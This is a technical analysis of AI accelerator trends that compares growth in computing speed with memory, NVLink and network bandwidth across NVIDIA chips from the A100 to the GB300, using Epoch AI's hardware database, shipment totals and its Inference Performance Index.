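*AI and Memory Wall* is the better guide to the history of the hardware behind AI. Developers moved from CPUs to GPUs and then to tensor cores, and each move increased the arithmetic available per byte of memory traffic. A trend based only on FP32 omits much of this change. The fast rate that Gholami and colleagues found also agrees closely with the top GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, so it is unlikely to be just an accident of the selection of processors.

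Epoch AI's rates are safer for forecasting because the speedup from introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain. Evidence from chips that already have tensor cores also supports using these rates. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold from the A100 to NVIDIA's B200 of 2024, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold. At that pace, the ratio of speed to bandwidth doubles roughly every five years.

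A forecast should still start from a chip's tensor-core speed. The H100 needs about 300 operations per byte in tensor-FP16. If that requirement doubles every 5.2 years, a comparable chip ten years later will need about 1,100. At 2.2 years, it will need about 7,000, and software will have to change far more to keep the chip busy.

Formats are still getting shorter, and NVIDIA's tensor cores now support 4-bit numbers, so the jumps may continue. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed. The memory also delivers twice as many numbers per second, so the operations needed on each number stay the same. Shorter formats can therefore keep raising the headline ratio for a while without making it harder to keep the chip supplied with numbers.

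## The database since 2024 and what newer chips show

Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) has been a public database since October 2024, according to its citation. It launched with over 100 accelerators and had over 180 by November 2026, nearly four times as many as in the sample used to calculate the 2023 growth rates.

The database includes a GPU or TPU if someone has used it to train a notable AI model, or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. Epoch AI also adds chips that were clearly built for machine learning, judging by their description, number formats or family. This wider rule makes the data less dependent on which chips researchers name in their papers, but it also lets in chips that few developers use. The database excludes CPUs, so nobody can use it to reproduce the early part of Gholami and colleagues' computing line.

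The specifications come from manufacturers' datasheets, and most prices from news coverage and price archives. Epoch AI dates a chip to the day customers could first buy, rent or use it, not counting pre-orders. That day may be long after the announcement. Versions of the same chip, such as the H100 for NVIDIA's own server boards and the H100 for PCIe slots, get separate rows. A trend line through every row would therefore count a design with many versions several times.

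### Reading the bandwidth columns

Many cells are empty because datasheets omit figures and some columns don't apply to some chips. An empty cell does not mean a chip lacks a feature. The A100, which Epoch AI uses as its example, has no INT4 figure even though its tensor cores support the format. The gaps are unlikely to be random, since well-documented chips from large manufacturers will have fewer of them.

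The units also differ. Only the rate between servers is in bits, and the others are in bytes. The A100's link inside the server, at 6.0e11 bytes per second, is therefore 24 times as fast as its link between servers, at 2.0e11 bits per second. Dividing the two figures without converting the units gives a ratio of only three.

The factor is only 12 for data moving one way, because NVLink's figure includes both directions and network speeds normally include only one. Epoch AI's definitions don't specify a direction, so users have to check each manufacturer's convention before comparing chips.

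Mixing sources can hide improvements between chip generations. Epoch AI's 2023 report gives the H100's NVLink bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the same figure for the newer GB200. But Wccftech reports 130 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 chips of the GB200's generation, or about 1.8 terabytes per second each. That is twice SemiAnalysis' figure, as one would expect if SemiAnalysis counts only one direction here too. Under NVIDIA's convention of counting both directions, NVLink bandwidth per chip doubled between the two generations.

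Two summary columns treat number formats differently. "ML OP/s" is a chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, so a chip that adds fast 8-bit arithmetic gets a higher figure. "Total processing performance" multiplies speed by the number of bits in the format, which makes it the better column for questions about the memory wall. The A100 does 3.1e14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 6.2e14 on 8-bit numbers, and both come to 5.0e15. Dividing this by memory bandwidth in bits per second gives about 400, the number of operations the A100 must do on each number it fetches to run at full speed in either format.

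Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer per-chip doubling time for either kind of bandwidth. Several of the ten entries in its *Data Insights* from September to December 2026 cover chips, but they all concern totals rather than figures per chip. The 2024 launch announcement gives a per-chip growth rate only for computing performance, at around 20% a year before the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

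That 20% is hard to reconcile with the 2023 report, in which computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. At 20% a year, speed would double every 3.8 years and grow only slightly faster than memory bandwidth, which doubles every 4.1 years, or grows 18% a year. If both rates were right, there would be hardly any memory wall. The announcement doesn't specify a number format or a period, and Rahman later got 36% a year for 16-bit speed from Epoch AI's data, so the 20% is a poor basis for a comparison with bandwidth.

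### NVIDIA's chips from the A100 to the B200

NVIDIA's data-centre chips provide a rough test of whether the 2023 rates hold for newer hardware. In the table below, speeds are for dense matrices, so they exclude gains from a feature that skips zeros. NVLink bandwidth is the total for both directions.

| Chip | Available from | Tensor-FP16 FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) | Operations per byte of memory traffic |
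|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | May 2020 | 3.1e14 | 1.6 | 600 | 201 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 9.9e14 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 |
| H200 | Mid-2024 | 9.9e14 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 2.25e15 | 8 | 1,800 | 281 |

SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed, so the 16-bit speed should be a quarter of that, or 2,250 trillion. This is 7.2 times the A100's speed, which agrees with the sevenfold increase in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The B200's date is the first quarter in which Epoch AI records sales of the chip.

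From the A100 to the B200 is about four and a half years:

| Quantity | Increase | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time per processor die (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-FP16 speed | 7.2-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, from the 40 GB A100 | 5.1-fold | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth, from the 80 GB A100 | 3.9-fold | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3-fold | 2.8 | 7.7 |

Flagship memory bandwidth has clearly grown faster than the 2023 trend of one doubling in about four years. This also holds when the comparison starts with NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 instead of the A100. The P100 had 732 gigabytes per second, and bandwidth doubled every 2.3 to 2.6 years between it and the B200, depending on the months chosen. This is close to the 2.68 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the fastest GPU of each year.

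Memory bandwidth has still grown more slowly than computing speed since 2020, but the size of the gap depends on which A100 is the starting point. The ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth doubles about every nine years measured from the 40-gigabyte version, and about every five measured from the 80-gigabyte version, which has faster memory. All of the increase came with the H100. The ratio then fell with the H200 and rose with the B200 to slightly below the H100's level. Bandwidth over NVLink, which links neighbouring chips, has lagged more. The ratio of computing speed to NVLink bandwidth is about 2.4 times as high for a B200 as for an A100.

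Bandwidth between servers has grown somewhat faster than NVLink bandwidth. The A100's figure in Epoch AI's database is 200 gigabits per second, and SemiAnalysis lists 800 for the B300, a 2025 update of the B200. That is a fourfold increase in about five years, or a doubling every two and a half years. Links between servers started from such a low level that they are still by far the slowest of the three routes.

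The memory manufacturer Micron describes a wider gap. According to 황 (2026), in *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"*, one of its engineers said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that AI computing speed triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. For the chips in the table, computing speed grew 2.4-fold over two years and memory bandwidth grew between 1.8- and 2.1-fold. Micron's memory figure fits reasonably well, but its computing figure is higher than 16-bit speeds support and may include the move to shorter number formats. Micron sells HBM, so it has an interest in presenting memory as the bottleneck.

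A few flagships from one company are not a random sample of AI chips, and with only two endpoints, a single unusual product can change the result greatly. The last column of the second table shows another reason for caution. The A100 and H100 each have one processor die (a single piece of silicon), while the B200 has two in one package. Per die, the B200 is only 14% faster than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has 19% more memory bandwidth. Most of the latest generation's improvement came from adding a second die.

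Computing speed per die doubled every 2.4 years and memory bandwidth per die every 3.3 to 4.6 years, surprisingly close to Epoch AI's 2023 rates. The match is partly luck, given how few chips are involved. Still, it suggests that the faster growth of recent flagships will continue only if manufacturers keep adding dies, which raises the cost and power of each package. Forecasts should therefore account for the number of dies, even if it may not matter to buyers who pay per package.

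Manufacturers also update memory and processors at different times, so the ratio between computing speed and memory bandwidth changes in steps. NVIDIA's H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100 and the same computing speed. AMD's MI325X has 6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, up from 5.3 in the MI300X, and the same 8-bit speed. By contrast, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB300 chips from NVIDIA has 50% more 4-bit speed than a rack of 72 GB200 chips, but the same memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second.

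That last change makes the chip harder to run at full speed, unlike an ordinary move to a shorter format. The GB300 is about three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, rather than the usual twice. To run at full speed, it therefore has to do roughly 940 operations on each 4-bit number it fetches, compared with 620 on each 8-bit number.

### The bandwidth of all chips shipped

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 had reached 70 million terabytes per second and was growing 4.1-fold per year, doubling every six months. The 4.1-year doubling time in the 2023 report is a separate figure, equivalent to growth of 18% a year.

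Most of the growth in total bandwidth came from selling more chips. If bandwidth per chip rose 35% to 44% a year, as it did from the A100 to the B200, the number of chips must have roughly tripled each year to account for the rest. This split is approximate because the average chip sold is not a flagship like the A100 or B200.

Epoch AI calculated the total by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. The shipment estimates cover NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI carried the uncertainty ranges of these estimates through the calculation by drawing many random samples. For chips sold in several versions, it used the bandwidth of the most popular version, or an average when it could not tell which sold best.

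Because NVIDIA's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, Epoch AI used a separate model to estimate each chip's share of shipments. It assumed that the H200's share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. It drew many possible curves and gave more weight to those that matched six figures based on public information. These included an H200 share of about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, about 55% in the fourth, and total production of roughly 2 million H200s. NVIDIA disclosed only one of the six figures, when its chief executive said it had sold 4 million H100s and H200s by October 2025. Epoch AI inferred the 2 million from a US rule that limits exports to China to half of American sales, and from press reports of how many chips the rule would allow. It estimated the quarterly shares from reports that mostly described the H200's ramp-up in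 words.

The modelled split has little effect on the total. Counting all 2 million H200s as H100s would lower the total by about 2.9 million terabytes per second, or 4%. Errors in the number of chips shipped could be larger. For the A100 in the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's 90% range is about 113,000 to 191,000 chips.

Epoch AI also gives ranges of 4.0- to 4.5-fold for annual growth and 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for the total. It repeated the calculation with randomly drawn chip versions and reported the middle 90% of the results. Because this tests only one assumption, the choice of chip versions, the ranges understate the overall uncertainty.

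The total counts chips that buyers have not yet installed and never subtracts chips they have retired. It leaves out everything sold before 2022, so the series starts near zero and its early growth is partly an artefact of the starting date. In the January 2026 version of the sales data, Google's chips first appear in late 2022 and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024. Adding these manufacturers partway through also makes growth look faster than it was.

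### Is memory catching up in total?

Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, and the newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses 3.4. Memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold per year, so bandwidth per unit of computing power has risen more than 20% a year, which seems to reverse the memory wall. The newsletter argues that in the long run, computing power limits how much AI the world can run because it grows more slowly than bandwidth.

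The individual chips make this hard to believe. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed. The conversion uses 8-bit arithmetic, judging by AMD's MI300X, which counts as 1.32 H100s, exactly the ratio of the two chips' 8-bit speeds. An A100 counts as 0.32. Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by its H100-equivalents gives:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent (TB/s) |
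|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 6.5 |
| H200 | 4.8 |
| MI300X | 4.0 |
| H100 | 3.35 |
| GB300 | 3.2 |

The A100 made up almost four-fifths of the computing capacity in the 2022 sales data, and it has the most bandwidth relative to its processing speed of any chip in this table. As buyers moved to the other chips, total bandwidth should have grown more slowly than total computing power. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China, has slow processing and fast memory, so its sales would have raised bandwidth relative to computing power, but Epoch AI counts fewer than a million of them in 2024.

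The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI fitted the two growth rates over different periods or in different ways. Both rates describe totals since 2022, but one is for chips shipped and the other is for capacity available. When totals start near zero, their fitted growth rates also depend heavily on where the fit begins. The difference between 4.1 and 3.3 is therefore weak evidence that memory is catching up. A proper comparison would use the same chips, quarters and fitting method for both.

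Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the growth rate of new sales, not of the accumulated total, so it isn't comparable with 4.1 either.

### The Inference Performance Index

Totals of peak speed and peak bandwidth don't show how much work the chips can actually do. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index compares chips by how much of a fixed workload each can serve, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

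Epoch AI's inference model from May 2026 is similar to the index but simpler, and it shows how these quantities interact. It estimates how fast a rack of 72 GB200s could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. The rack has to read all the weights for each round of new tokens, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second. Reading the KV cache adds about half a microsecond per user. The rack can process the next group of users' prompts while it waits for memory, so the total time is either the total arithmetic time or the total data movement time, whichever is longer. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory limits the speed up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic limits it beyond that.

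Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak computing speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The estimated output of a rack fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% is low partly because the May model had no separate term for traffic between chips, so it counted the time spent on that traffic as lost memory bandwidth. The November index adds communication between chips, among other things.

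The index gives newer chips a much larger advantage than their specifications do. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), it rates a GB300 roughly 25 times as high as an H100 for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps). The GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the NVLink bandwidth.

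Part of the difference comes from how many chips share a fast connection. The GB300 and B300 use the same type of processor, but the GB300 works in groups of 72 and the B300 in groups of eight. Per chip, the GB300 scores 1.9 times as high as the B300 on the index. The B300 in turn scores about 13 times as high as the H100.

Memory capacity could explain much of that factor. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would leave 140 for users' KV caches. Eight B300s have about 2,140 gigabytes, so they would have 1,640 left, nearly 12 times as much. Agents build up long histories, and each needs its own cache, so the H100s would run out of memory after a few users and have to reread all the weights for a very small batch. This calculation uses the size of Kimi K2.6, and the B300s' advantage would be much smaller for a model that takes up less of the H100s' memory.

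The same effect explains why the index grows faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data and found that capacity for agent workloads rose 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. A GB300 adds 2.5 times as much computing capacity as an H100 but 25 times as much agent capacity, so total agent capacity depends mostly on sales of the newest racks. Once these racks make up most of the installed chips, the two growth rates should converge, unless the next generation brings a similar jump. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the successor to these chips, appeared in published benchmark results in November 2026.

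The 4.6-fold increase is a modelled figure for one year and one kind of work. The B300 and GB300 have no more memory bandwidth than the B200, so the increase doesn't mean that memory bandwidth per chip has started growing faster than computing speed. For long agent tasks, the gains came largely from fitting more users into memory and connecting more chips at full speed. A doubling time for memory bandwidth doesn't measure either of these.
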